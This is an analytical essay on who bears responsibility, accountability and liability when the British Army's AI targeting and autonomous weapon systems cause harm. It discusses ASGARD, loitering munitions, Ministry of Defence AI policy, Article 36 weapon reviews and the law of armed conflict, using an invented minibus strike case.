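# Who answers for what the British Army's autonomous systems do

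## The Army, its autonomous systems and the kinds of responsibility

An autonomous weapon chooses for itself how to reach a goal that people have given it, for example where to fly, which vehicle to attack and when to attack it. The British Army already uses software that picks out and ranks targets, and it is buying drones and ground robots that can do part of the search for targets. Sooner or later, one of these systems will harm someone whom nobody had a right to harm. When a gunner fires on the wrong vehicle, the inquiry begins with the gunner, but if a machine picked the vehicle, the inquiry has to consider the officer who launched the machine, the operator who could have stopped it, the officials who bought it and the firms that built it. Each of them can blame the others with some justification.

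### Automated and autonomous

The Army takes its definitions from the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's internal policy *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) defines an autonomous system as one that can act on high-level goals from human operators. Such a system perceives its surroundings and can choose, from several possible courses of action, one that will bring about what its operators want. An automated system may need just as little human help, but it performs only pre-programmed actions.

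A drone that flies to coordinates a soldier has typed in, and explodes there, is automated. It would be autonomous if the soldier instead entered an area and a type of target, such as "armoured vehicles", and the drone had to search the area, compare what its camera picked up with what it learned in training, and dive on a match.

A system can count as autonomous even if its operator has an abort button, because the Ministry of Defence describes an autonomous system as one that does not depend on human oversight and control, "although these may still be present". The Ministry also accepts that the overall activity of such a system may be predictable while its individual actions are not. A commander may know that a drone will attack vehicles in a certain valley without knowing which ones, and much of the argument about fault is over whether that kind of foresight is enough to hold the commander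 responsible.

The Ministry describes autonomy as a continuum from manual operation through automatic to fully autonomous. It concedes that there is no agreed definition, and warns that the higher levels typically leave less room for human decisions. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) quotes the Ministry as having "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon", and as requiring "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The first phrase covers only the far end of the continuum, so a weapon can be autonomous in the Ministry's own sense and still fall outside that statement. The second phrase means that the amount of human control varies with the circumstances. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) calls it "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

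### What the Army has, and how far along it is

ASGARD, the Army's best-known programme in this field, is a network that joins sensors, software and weapons so that a headquarters can find a target, decide about it and strike it faster. It is also the easiest programme to misdescribe, because it is not itself a weapon. The Ministry of Defence promised "rapid targeting and decision-support to personnel" in a press release.

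Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* (2025) draws on press accounts to describe how the network ran during a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025. Any sensor could feed it, whether a drone, a radar or a soldier's own eyes. Software from the firm Helsing identified targets, and software from another firm, Anduril, moved the data between units. Targets then went to a further stage for legal review, an estimate of the harm to civilians and the choice of a weapon. A human stayed "in the loop", which ordinarily means that a person must approve a strike.

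On those facts ASGARD is mostly what JSP 936 classes as a digital system, one that puts out information rather than moving and acting physically. The Ministry worries that digital systems make subtler mistakes, because a wrong but credible output can lead an operator into a bad decision. However, Drone Wars UK also cites a report in The i Paper that the system is technically capable of running without human oversight, and that insiders did not rule this out if ethical and legal considerations changed. If the Army dropped the approval step, the same software and drones would together amount to an autonomous weapon, with no new purchases needed.

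ASGARD is best described as an unfinished system that deployed troops are already using. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence said it was "being delivered" to British troops with the NATO force in Estonia. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*, reported that hundreds of soldiers used the wider targeting network on Exercise Arrcade Strike in May 2026. Defence Leaders (2026), a trade site, calls ASGARD "already operational" in Estonia and puts its funding at £370 million over four years. But the Ministry did not name the 26 companies that will develop ASGARD's decision-making software, on four-year contracts, until January 2026.

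ASGARD may never be finished in the ordinary sense. General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, told a London conference in 2026 that it changes every 8 to 12 weeks, according to a Romanian account of the speech, Digi24's *Un moment «tanc versus cal» al secolului nostru*. He also claimed that it had cut the planning cycle of a corps, a formation of tens of thousands of soldiers, from 72 hours to one. Software that changes this often is seldom exactly the version that was tested, and this matters more legally than the faster planning does.

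Loitering munitions are drones that carry a warhead, circle an area, look for a target and dive on it. The Army more often uses the term "one-way effectors", which covers anything that flies out and does not come back, whether or not it loiters. Helsing's HX-2 and the British-made DART 250, a jet-powered drone with a range of 250 km, both appeared on the exercise in Estonia. The DART's manufacturer says it carries a seeker that can home in on jamming equipment. Such a drone is near the automated end of the scale when it is sent against a fixed depot. It is somewhat closer to the autonomous end when it hunts for jammers by their signals, because what it hits then depends on what it senses.

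The Army has used these weapons on exercise and has ordered some, in modest numbers judging by the published contracts. Shephard Media's *Further investments in OWE and launchers to boost British Army deep fires* lists two contracts of £5.9 million each, one for launchers that the Army had tried with the DART 250 and one for a different one-way drone, the Nyan. *UK DIP 2026* (Barton and MacDonald, 2026) shows a British soldier holding another one-way drone, the Bolt, on exercise in Finland in May 2026. In *UK drone transformation to strengthen armed forces*, the Ministry of Defence promises major investment in loitering munitions and other cheap autonomous systems, including £50 million over twelve months for RAPSTONE, the Army's scheme for getting new equipment to soldiers quickly.

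The Army has so far used uncrewed ground vehicles as scouts. *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network* (West, 2026) reported in November that two GEREON robots, small tracked vehicles from the company ARX Robotics, found targets and passed them into ASGARD on Exercise Haraka Storm in Kenya. One battalion also used the GEREON as a sentry on a supply route. The company claims that the link made the cycle of sensing, deciding and striking ten times faster, but this figure doesn't measure how often the robot mistakes one kind of vehicle for another. The Army's first contract with ARX was for versions that carry surveillance equipment, not guns. But *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* (Szondy, 2026) describes the robots as linking with HX-2 drones as well as with the network, so a scout's mistake could spread a long way through these links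 before anyone with a weapon saw it.

Armed drones that would fly alongside the Army's Apache helicopters are still in development under a programme called NYX, with £220 million in funding. Many of the Army's other new drones are only for surveillance. In September 2026 the government signed a contract for the AR5, a long-endurance surveillance aircraft, and had almost finished taking delivery of more than a thousand small drones, most of them for reconnaissance, according to the Ministry of Defence's *New 'spy' drones to give Army greater powers on the battlefield*.

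Defensive weapons have the longest record of firing without a person pulling the trigger. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes air-defence systems that detect an incoming threat and respond faster than an operator could, and says that armed forces have used them for over 20 years. Its British example is Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on Royal Navy ships that the Army does not currently use. The Army's nearest equivalent is Trophy, an Israeli system that senses a rocket or missile coming at a tank and fires at it. The Ministry chose it in 2021 for the Challenger 3, a tank then still in development. In the Ministry's terms these systems are automated, meaning that a fixed condition, roughly that something fast is approaching, triggers a fixed response. They can still hurt people, such as infantry standing too near the tank, but whoever switches on the automatic mode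 knows what sort of thing it will shoot at, and the machine has little scope to misjudge who is a combatant.

The Army expects to move further along the scale. Its 2022 draft approach to robotics sketched three stages, in which soldiers first control machines as tools, later give them tasks, and finally only supervise machines that outperform people. How quickly the Army moves through these stages depends on trust. Walker said in his 2026 speech that he expected many more autonomous and remotely operated systems on NATO's eastern flank within a year, ready to strike in under 30 minutes.

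### An invented case

The following case is fictional. It assumes that the Army has reached the stage of supervision, although public accounts of its exercises do not show this. The other parts of the case are ordinary.

A British battlegroup, a force of several hundred soldiers or more built around one battalion, is fighting abroad beside an ally. It sends 12 loitering munitions into an area of 12 square kilometres for 30 minutes to attack armoured vehicles. A major approves the area, the type of target and the duration, but not each attack. When a munition is about to attack, an operator receives an alert and has 20 seconds to abort.

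One munition destroys a minibus. Five civilians die and two suffer injuries.

A British company makes the munition, and a US firm trained the recognition model that sorts what its camera sees into armoured vehicles and everything else. The model was updated nine days before the strike, and nobody retested it on the vehicles people drive in that area.

By the Ministry's definition this munition is autonomous, even though it has an abort button. Its operators gave it a goal and it selected the minibus. Nobody in the battlegroup decided to attack a minibus, so the first defence everyone will offer is that the machine did it. But people made many other decisions. The major decided that the area was suitable for a weapon that picks its own targets. Someone decided that 20 seconds was long enough, and someone let the updated model go to the front untested. In those 20 seconds, the operator either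 judged the target sound or made no judgement at all. These people may work in different organisations and even different countries, and some of them made their decisions months before the strike. Several facts are deliberately left open, including what the alert showed the operator, because the legal answers depend on them.

### Who the Army is in law

The British Army has no legal personality, although the families would be right, in ordinary speech, to say that it killed their relatives. Unlike a company or a local council, it cannot own property, sign contracts or appear in court under its own name. Its soldiers serve the Crown, which here means the state in its executive role, and the Crown acts through the Ministry of Defence. The Ministry placed the contracts for ASGARD.

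Until 1947 nobody could sue the Crown for a civil wrong such as negligence. The Crown Proceedings Act of that year ended the general immunity, and a claimant now brings the case against the government department concerned, as the titles of two well-known cases from the Iraq war show. Families of British soldiers who blamed poor equipment and planning for the deaths brought *Smith v Ministry of Defence*, and relatives of Iraqis who died in Basra brought *Al-Skeini v Secretary of State for Defence*. A claim therefore does not fail just because the Army has no legal personality. But the answer to "is the Army liable?" depends on whether the question is about the state, the Ministry or a particular soldier.

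Political responsibility rests with the Secretary of State for Defence, who answers to Parliament for what the Army does. JSP 936 applies this to AI projects: senior leaders must review the ethical risks and keep evidence of their decisions, so that ministers, and through them Parliament, have assurance that the use of AI is safe and responsible. Ministers also answer to Parliament before anything goes wrong. When the government published its defence spending plan in June 2026, for example, a minister told MPs about £5 billion for drones across the three services, as the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement* records.

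The duty belongs to the office, so a minister may have to answer for something that happened under a predecessor, which can look odd. Drone Wars UK recounts that in the summer of 2026 John Healey resigned as Defence Secretary, Dan Jarvis succeeded him, and Wes Streeting soon replaced Jarvis. If the minibus strike had happened that May, Streeting would have been explaining it to Parliament in September.

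### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility, accountability and liability are different things, though people who argue about military AI tend to use the words interchangeably. Responsibility is having a task and the duty to do it properly. The major is responsible for the choice of area, target type and duration. Accountability is owing an explanation to somebody entitled to demand one, and taking the consequences if it is poor. The major owes one to superior officers, and the Secretary of State owes one to Parliament. Liability, the narrowest of the three, exists where the law attaches a definite consequence to what someone did or failed to do, such as a prison sentence, an award of damages or a state's duty to make reparation.

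JSP 936 covers the first two. In it, the Ministry holds that people, as "unique moral agents", keep responsibility and accountability for the lawful and ethical use of AI, and that a system's behaviour is not solely its operator's responsibility. Those who govern a project must identify a responsible person for each factor that contributes to the outcome, including the correctness of the training data. If they had done this properly in the invented case, they would have identified who was responsible for the missing retest.

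The person named would not necessarily owe the victims anything, because JSP 936 is policy, not law, and a breach of it does not by itself give anyone a claim. The Secretary of State is accountable for strikes he has never heard of, but will rarely be personally liable for them. A software firm may have to pay damages without ever facing questions in the House of Commons. An official who promises that "a human will always be responsible" could mean any of the three kinds of responsibility, so it is worth asking which.

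Liability itself takes four forms, and a single strike can give rise to all of them.

The United Kingdom can be liable as a state under international law. The claim normally comes from another state, such as the one whose citizens died, and the UN's International Law Commission collected most of the rules in a set of articles in 2001. The claim depends on attribution, the legal step that treats someone's conduct as a state's. A state that has broken its obligations must stop and make good the harm, often with money. Under these rules no one goes to prison, and the families usually have no direct claim. The invented case is more complicated because two states, the UK and its ally, may have contributed to the strike.

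Individuals can be liable under criminal and service law, the kind of responsibility that can lead to imprisonment. Under the Armed Forces Act 2006, British soldiers remain subject to English criminal law wherever they serve, and the Court Martial can try them. Service law adds offences that civilians do not face, such as performing a duty negligently. The International Criminal Court Act 2001 makes war crimes punishable in British courts. It also includes command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for crimes by forces under their control that they failed to prevent or punish. A programmer at a defence firm would normally be outside service law but still subject to criminal law.

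The Ministry of Defence can be liable in civil claims, in which the families or the two survivors sue for compensation in an English court, typically for negligence or under the Human Rights Act 1998. If they win, the judge orders the Ministry to pay, but nobody is convicted. The Ministry has defences that ordinary employers do not have. The best known is combat immunity, which bars negligence claims over acts during actual or imminent fighting.

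Companies can be liable too, to the victims for carelessness or a defective product and to the Ministry for breach of contract. If the Ministry has already paid the victims, it may seek a contribution, the share of the loss that another liable party ought to bear. That share is hard to work out when several firms supply parts of a system. The ASGARD contracts, for instance, fall into five lots, with separate ones for preparing data, for pre-trained models and for the applications that run on them, so several firms may have contributed to a wrong label on a screen. Even with only two firms, as in the invented case, the British maker can blame the US firm's model, and the US firm can blame the way the maker installed it or the Army used it. The US firm may also argue that an English court has no power over it.

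## Duties before a system is fielded

The Ministry of Defence has rules for the decisions that came before the minibus strike in the invented case, from buying the munition to updating its recognition model. The United Kingdom is bound by treaty to carry out legal reviews of new weapons, but nearly all the other rules are the Ministry's own policy.

### The legal review of new weapons

The UK has joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, and is therefore bound by its Article 36. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or a new "means or method of warfare", the article requires it to determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break the Protocol or any other rule of international law that applies to that state. Many other members appear to neglect this duty. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article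 36 Legal Review*, cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews, although more than 170 have joined the Protocol.

The Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) assigns British weapon reviews to three lawyers, one each from the Navy, the Army and the Air Force, at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre in Shrivenham. The centre is outside the three services' chains of command, so the generals who want a weapon do not command the lawyers who review it. One lawyer follows the project, then writes and signs the review. The procurement team checks that the lawyer has understood the technology, and a second lawyer then signs too.

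The lawyers review a weapon three times: when the Ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular product, and when the finished equipment enters service. This timetable is Ministry policy, since Article 36 leaves the method to each state. *DSA 03-OME Part 1 (JSP 520)* (2019), a Ministry of Defence code for people who buy munitions, requires the project team to request each review and keep a copy permanently. Urgent purchases are not exempt. The lawyers can give their advice orally and write it up later, but they must give it before the equipment enters service.

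The same code lists what the reviewer considers:

- whether a treaty or another rule of international law bans or restricts the weapon
- whether it is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering
- whether soldiers can use it discriminately
- whether it may cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment
- whether likely changes in the law would affect it

The lawyer may ask for a technical description of the system, the types of target it was designed for, its accuracy in trials, and its failure rates.

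For a weapon that chooses its own targets, the requirement about discriminate use matters most, but it is a low bar because the weapon only has to be capable of such use. A munition that sometimes mistakes a minibus for an armoured vehicle could still pass, because a commander could use it lawfully in a desert with no civilian traffic. The lawyers in the invented case could therefore have been right to approve the munition, but their approval would do very little to establish whether it was lawful to launch it over an area with civilian traffic.

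The conditions attached to a weapon's approval are more useful to a commander than the approval itself. British reviewers can record limits on how the Army may use a weapon. Buchan imagines a robot vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately in other conditions. He thinks the reviewer should turn such results into guidance for commanders. A reviewer of the invented munition might have limited its use to regions where its trials had included the local vehicles.

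The Ministry of Defence accepts that the duty to review also covers data links, target acquisition equipment and software for processing target data, which would seem to include much of ASGARD. Buchan argues that such software needs review even if it only advises a person who decides whom to attack. He treats Lavender, the Israeli system that marks suspected members of armed groups as possible targets, as a means of warfare because it feeds the targeting process, even though people make the final decisions. Software that only maps terrain would fall outside the duty.

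The Ministry also cannot rely on anyone else's review. British lawyers must assess a weapon even if an ally already uses it, partly because the two countries may have signed different treaties. Buchan extends the point to a manufacturer's assurances. An ally's clearance is therefore no defence if the UK is accused of failing to review a weapon.

The public rarely learns what a review concluded, or whether it took place, but ministers still rely on these reviews. Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, referred to them in connection with "the acceptability of particular weapons" in a 2022 answer to a parliamentary question, according to *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), a page on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records.

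A case from about a decade earlier shows how much trust this requires. The armed forces minister, Nick Harvey, told MPs that a Ministry review had found depleted uranium weapons permissible under the Geneva Conventions, but there had been no review. The campaign group Article 36 quotes a Guardian report that Harvey apologised for a mistake made "in good faith" and ordered officials to carry out a review. In July 2012 the government announced that a review had found the Army's depleted uranium tank round, Charm-3, capable of lawful use in a war between states (Parallel Parliament, 2012). If the minister responsible could be wrong about whether a review existed, the families of the minibus passengers would have little hope of finding out for themselves.

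### When a changed system counts as new

Article 36 covers "new" weapons, but a drone's recognition model can change a great deal without any visible change to the drone. The Ministry's published statements differ slightly on when a change calls for another review. In 2016 it promised one after "any change" in a system's use or capability, while the 2019 code refers to new versions and "significant modifications".

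Buchan argues that a system should be reviewed again only after a material change, judged case by case. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but altering defensive software so that it pursues an enemy through the enemy's own networks would. He opposes the view, which Australia has adopted for autonomous weapons, that review should continue throughout a system's life.

Under Buchan's test, retraining a model that selects targets should usually require a fresh review. A munition's capabilities depend on what its model recognises, which retraining can change unintentionally. In catastrophic forgetting, for example, a model learns something new and gets worse at something it used to do well. An update meant to find camouflaged tanks could make the munition worse at telling a troop carrier from a minibus. The Ministry could reasonably skip a review for a correction to the battery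 display, but to skip one after retraining the target-selection model, it would need test results showing that nothing important had changed.

Sending an unchanged system somewhere new raises the same question, because the 2016 promise covers changes in use as well as in capability. A reviewer has to judge a weapon against its normal or expected use. Trials among northern European vehicles are poor evidence of how a system will behave where civilians drive old military trucks. Buchan warns that systems trained on limited data may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings.

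The reviewers' workload is also a problem. If ASGARD changes every 8 to 12 weeks, as General Walker claimed, and each change alters its capability, the 2016 promise would require at least four reviews a year for this programme alone. The same lawyers also review weapons for the other two services, and the public record does not show whether their team has grown since 2019. Going by its own web page, the Ministry of Defence had not updated its account of the process by May 2026, and that account contains no rule on how often a retrained model should be reviewed again.

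More lawyers would not solve everything, because many AI systems are "black boxes" whose developers cannot always explain a particular result. Buchan points out that, without an explanation, a good test record may be due more to luck than to judgement. An enemy may also disguise an object to fool the model. Where engineers cannot reassure the reviewer, Buchan suggests strict conditions, such as defensive use only or direct human control throughout. If those would not be enough, the reviewer should refuse approval.

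### Risk ratings and named people

JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, applies from the moment a project considers using AI. The project team must take legal advice at the start and assess ethical risk, then repeat the assessment if a material change to the project alters the risk. Each use of AI receives one overall rating, which combines the severity and likelihood of harm and determines who must approve the use.

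The organisation running the project, such as the Army, can approve minor or moderate risks and may delegate that approval further down. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves large investments. Severe and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the Ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

The rating measures residual risk, which is the risk left if every safeguard is in place and works as intended. If the team behind the invented munition counted the operator's 20-second chance to abort as a safeguard, it would be assuming that operators catch most mistakes. That assumption would lower the rating and perhaps keep the decision inside the Army, but the calculation doesn't test it. If operators seldom catch mistakes in 20 seconds, the most senior people in the Ministry may never consider a weapon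 that they should have considered.

The policy gives "special attention" to AI in kinetic effects (physical effects such as an explosion), a category that includes weapons. Project teams must refer weapons to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which sets the Ministry's AI policy, but the sentence that creates this duty ends with the condition that the ethical risk "warrants top-level departmental ownership". It is unclear whether this condition applies to weapons or only to the other projects in the sentence. If it applies to weapons, a team that rates its own weapon's ethical risk as moderate need not refer it.

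The policy's most useful requirement for anyone trying to establish fault later is that projects name the people responsible. A project must have a responsible person for each contributing factor, such as the training data, and a statement of where humans are involved and who is ultimately accountable. It needs this statement for every agreed context of use, and must re-examine the arrangement when the context changes. The team must also analyse how it has divided the work between people and machine, to ensure that there is "no accountability gap". For the invented munition, these records ought to name whoever decided that 20 seconds was long enough.

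According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Army and 16 other defence organisations each have a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who makes sure that the organisation has the right processes and training. Each organisation also sends the Second Permanent Under Secretary a yearly statement of assurance, with evidence that auditors can check. RAISOs do not test or certify any system, and project staff manage most risks locally. An Army RAISO could therefore fairly deny having approved an update to a munition's model, but could less easily deny responsibility if the Army had no procedure for catching such updates.

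When a system moves from developers to an operational command, the outgoing RAISO must check that the receiving organisation has proper lines of accountability, and the new RAISO must understand and accept the risk. The Ministry expects more of these handovers, and some organisations are setting up groups to keep oversight continuous. But the rule concerns transfers of AI between organisations, and an update that a supplier sends to a munition the Army already holds is not obviously a transfer. Such an update could therefore arrive without any RAISO having to accept the risk.

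If the UK wants to use a model developed abroad, the RAISO or a delegate must be satisfied that the model and its data meet British policy, and must have a statement of ethical assurance. This applies even if the UK trains the model further, and it would cover the US firm's recognition model. The rule is weaker when Britain shares its own AI with a partner: the RAISO "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with British policy. JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice.

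If an AI system presents unacceptable ethical risks, for instance because severe harm is occurring, the people in charge must safely halt its deployment or development until they can manage the risk. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The policy also requires staff to monitor the system's performance and surroundings so that they notice these problems.

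### Safety standards and test evidence

Two defence standards cover engineering safety. Def Stan 00-056 sets out how to manage the safety of a whole system, and Def Stan 00-055 deals with its software and other programmable parts. Applying them produces evidence in the form of an analysis of what could go wrong and an argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Because they are not statutes, a supplier's obligation to meet one normally comes from a contract.

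The two standards also leave gaps for AI. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that Def Stan 00-055 covers machine learning but no other kind of AI. It covers a model that learned to recognise vehicles from photographs, for example, but a team using another technique may have to work out additional safety measures. JSP 936 calls for compliance with both standards "where appropriate", and leaves the project to judge when that is.

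The testing rules in JSP 936 require a team to define a system's operational design domain, the range of conditions it is designed for, and to show that it works throughout that range, including at the edges. The team must also show that the system behaves safely outside those conditions. After an update, the tests must cover old behaviour as well as new, because further training can make a model lose abilities it had before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Anyone who reuses or retrains an existing model must first understand its known errors and weaknesses.

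In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, the Ministry's technical hub for AI, published an AI Practitioner's Handbook to help teams and suppliers put this into practice. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes its "model cards", short documents that record a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations and that staff keep up to date. A system card does the same for the system the model runs in. If the munition had a model card and somebody had revised it after the update, the card should have shown that trials had never covered the local vehicles. The handbook treats assurance as a process to repeat throughout a system's life, which suits software that keeps changing. Its section on law, ethics and governance was still unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

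### How the policy gives way

JSP 936 is less strict than its use of "must" suggests. In the cover note, the Ministry of Defence describes the policy as "the aiming point or ideal end state" in many respects, because the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. By doing this, a project that has missed a compulsory requirement may still be meeting the Ministry's expectations.

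Teams may also tailor the requirements, because some kinds of AI cannot meet all of them. This is sensible for an algorithm whose individual decisions nobody can trace, but it could also tempt a team in a hurry. A team that tailors the requirements must assess and manage the extra risk, and if it skips the assessment it has not complied.

Some of the guidance is not public. The published policy is Part 1, but the framework for assessing ethical risk belongs in Part 2, which the Ministry planned to develop during 2024 while circulating preliminary versions internally. At least some of Part 2 exists, since a list of *Supporting Resources* on a military ethics website includes a Part 2 risk assessment toolkit. Part 1 gives the five ratings but not the criteria for choosing between them, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether "moderate" was a reasonable rating for a particular weapon.

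In its October 2025 report, the Ministry of Defence said its use of responsible AI practices was at a "formative stage", with gaps in skills and data management, though over half of its organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The Army contributed a reminder that "governance should not be overly bureaucratic". The Ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that in December officials were considering a refresh of the policy, with "governance clarity" as one possible theme, while staff were still working out relationships after a reorganisation of the department. JSP 936 is meant to be reviewed at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026, but the 2024 text still appears to be current.

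In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) count almost 50 paragraphs on ethics in the relevant part of JSP 936 and three on law, and find nothing about law in the passages on assurance. They fear that firms, which have no duty to make products that comply with the law of armed conflict, will build systems that the Ministry of Defence must then either redesign at great expense or use at the risk of breaking the law.

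The Ministry could correctly answer that the Article 36 process runs separately and that its ethical principles do not displace any legal duty, but someone still has to make sure that the project team contacts the lawyers. For large or risky projects, JSP 936 recommends an ethics manager, whose role should include checking that the team has taken legal advice. Since this is only a recommendation, the criticism largely stands.

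### Whether a breach gives anyone a claim

Nobody can sue the Ministry simply for breaking JSP 936. The policy says that people whose well-being AI may affect must have "clearly signposted avenues for redress", but it leaves the details to internal policy that the public version omits. The passage is mainly about reporting ethical concerns and is unlikely to support a bereaved family's claim.

A breach of the Ministry of Defence's policy can still matter in court. English judges generally expect a public body to follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to, and a person with a sufficient interest can ask them to review a decision on that ground. If the challenge succeeds, the court usually declares the decision unlawful or orders the Ministry to take it again, and seldom awards damages. The Ministry could also defend a departure by pointing out that the policy allows for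 tailoring and gradual compliance. A breach would probably be more useful as evidence in a negligence claim over how the Ministry bought or prepared the weapon, because the policy shows which precautions the Ministry itself thought necessary.

Article 36 is binding law, but it operates between states. English courts do not enforce a treaty that Parliament has not brought into domestic law, and the legislation on the Geneva Conventions punishes their gravest breaches but does not let anyone sue over a missing weapons review. The family of a dead passenger would therefore have no direct claim under Article 36, even if the Ministry had never reviewed the munition.

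### The untested update

The clearest failure in the invented case is that nobody retested the model after the update. JSP 936 required tests of both old and new behaviour, and nobody had tested the model on local vehicles. Skipping these tests could have complied with the policy only if there had been a recorded decision to tailor the requirement, with an assessment of the added risk. The risk owner should have demanded the tests or kept the old version in use.

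Saying that the US firm had tested its own model would not excuse the Army, because the RAISO's side still had to be satisfied about foreign AI, and the risk owner had to understand the retrained model's weaknesses before using it. Lack of time is a better excuse, but still a weak one. Nine days might not have been enough for a full trial, but they were enough to ask the Shrivenham lawyers for oral advice and to run the new model on pictures of local minibuses and trucks. If even that was impossible, the Army could have sent the munitions out with the old model or not sent them.

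The lawyers' approval of the munition covered the version they saw and the use they expected. Whether it extends to the updated model depends on what the update changed, which nobody could know without testing it. Because the project team did not test the update, it cannot claim that the change was too small to need a fresh review.

The firm may also have sent the update through an automatic channel, without anyone in the Ministry approving it. The firm would then be the obvious party to blame, but the Army would still bear some responsibility. When an AI's makers intend to modify it, the Ministry must have procedures that keep its behaviour acceptable after each change. Somebody also decided to accept a weapon whose model the supplier could replace without asking.

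The old model might have picked out the same minibus, so none of this proves that the update caused the five deaths. But it does mean the Army had to stop using the munition once it learned of the strike, until someone at the right level had reviewed it. If another battlegroup launched the same version the next morning, its commander and the officials who left it in service could no longer claim ignorance.

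## Duties of the commander who uses the system

Someone in the battlegroup still had to decide whether to launch the munitions over those 12 square kilometres that day, whatever had gone wrong before they arrived. The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan, approve and carry out attacks. Under the UK's *Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2004 and has amended since, the main duties fall on anyone with discretion over how to carry out an attack, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. The major chose the area, the type of target and the duration, and so clearly had that discretion. The operator, who could only abort, had the narrower duty of stopping an attack that was going wrong.

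### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, which also contains the duty to review new weapons. Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction, which is to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if, for example, the attacker does not aim at a specific military objective or uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at one. Troops who fire rockets in the general direction of a town break this rule even if one happens to hit a barracks.

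Proportionality, also in Article 51, limits attacks even on genuine military targets. An attack is unlawful if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty sets no ratio. The rule compares the gain and the harm that the attacker expected, so a terrible result does not by itself prove a breach. Army Technology's *Precision weapons and preventing collateral damage* explains that a commander who weighed the available information in good faith may have acted lawfully even if circumstances then changed disastrously.

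Article 57 also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and must give up an attack if they expect it to be disproportionate. They must warn civilians where circumstances permit, but circumstances seldom permit a warning when the target can drive away.

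When the UK ratified the Protocol in 1998, it recorded how it understood some of these words. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Commanders have to decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and the advantage that counts is that of the attack as a whole. These statements protect commanders from being judged in hindsight, but they are much less help to a commander who never asked for information. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces had besieged Sarajevo. The trial judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. A fact that the major could have learned by sending the supplier one message would probably count as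 available.

### Approving an area

When a commander approves a strike on one vehicle, verification means finding out what that vehicle is, but a commander who approves an area has no particular vehicle to check, because the munition selects one only after launch. The Protocol does not mention autonomous weapons or expressly require a person to approve each target, so lawyers disagree about how much of the verification a machine may do.

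Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that the law requires a reasoning process that "can't be outsourced", according to Army Technology. Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, told the same committee that no machine could weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so using one for that would be unlawful. The British government takes a more relaxed view, describing the law of armed conflict in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) as an effective framework that applies whatever the technology.

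In the invented case the two sides may disagree only slightly. The munition just sorts vehicles into classes and attacks one class, so the major has to judge proportionality for the whole operation before launch. The major has handed over part of the verification to the munition. A commander who relies on a scout with poor eyesight is responsible for that choice, and the same should apply to a recognition model. The major's precautions therefore have to account for the model's error rate.

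Area approval has some precedent in British forces. For about 20 years the RAF has had Brimstone, an anti-armour missile that can search for vehicles with its own radar after launch. The crew can confine that search to a chosen area. British forces in Afghanistan needed more certainty about each target, so the Ministry bought a version that can also follow a laser that a person keeps on the target.

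The major must also establish that any armoured vehicles found in that area during those 30 minutes will be enemy vehicles in use, because not every armoured vehicle is a military objective. Armies use armoured ambulances, which the law protects as long as they do only medical work, and peacekeepers and journalists travel in armoured cars. In the invented case, an ally is fighting beside the battlegroup, and some of the armoured vehicles in the area may belong to it. A crew may also have climbed out with their hands up. A system whose model recognised armoured vehicles perfectly would still attack all of these, so the major needs ordinary military intelligence to rule them out.

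The major directed the munitions at a class of military objects, and they strike vehicles one at a time, which is an advantage over shelling the whole area. Launching them would therefore not be indiscriminate merely because the major could not predict which vehicles they would hit. The attack could become indiscriminate if the model performed so badly in the local traffic that the munitions were hitting military and civilian vehicles more or less alike.

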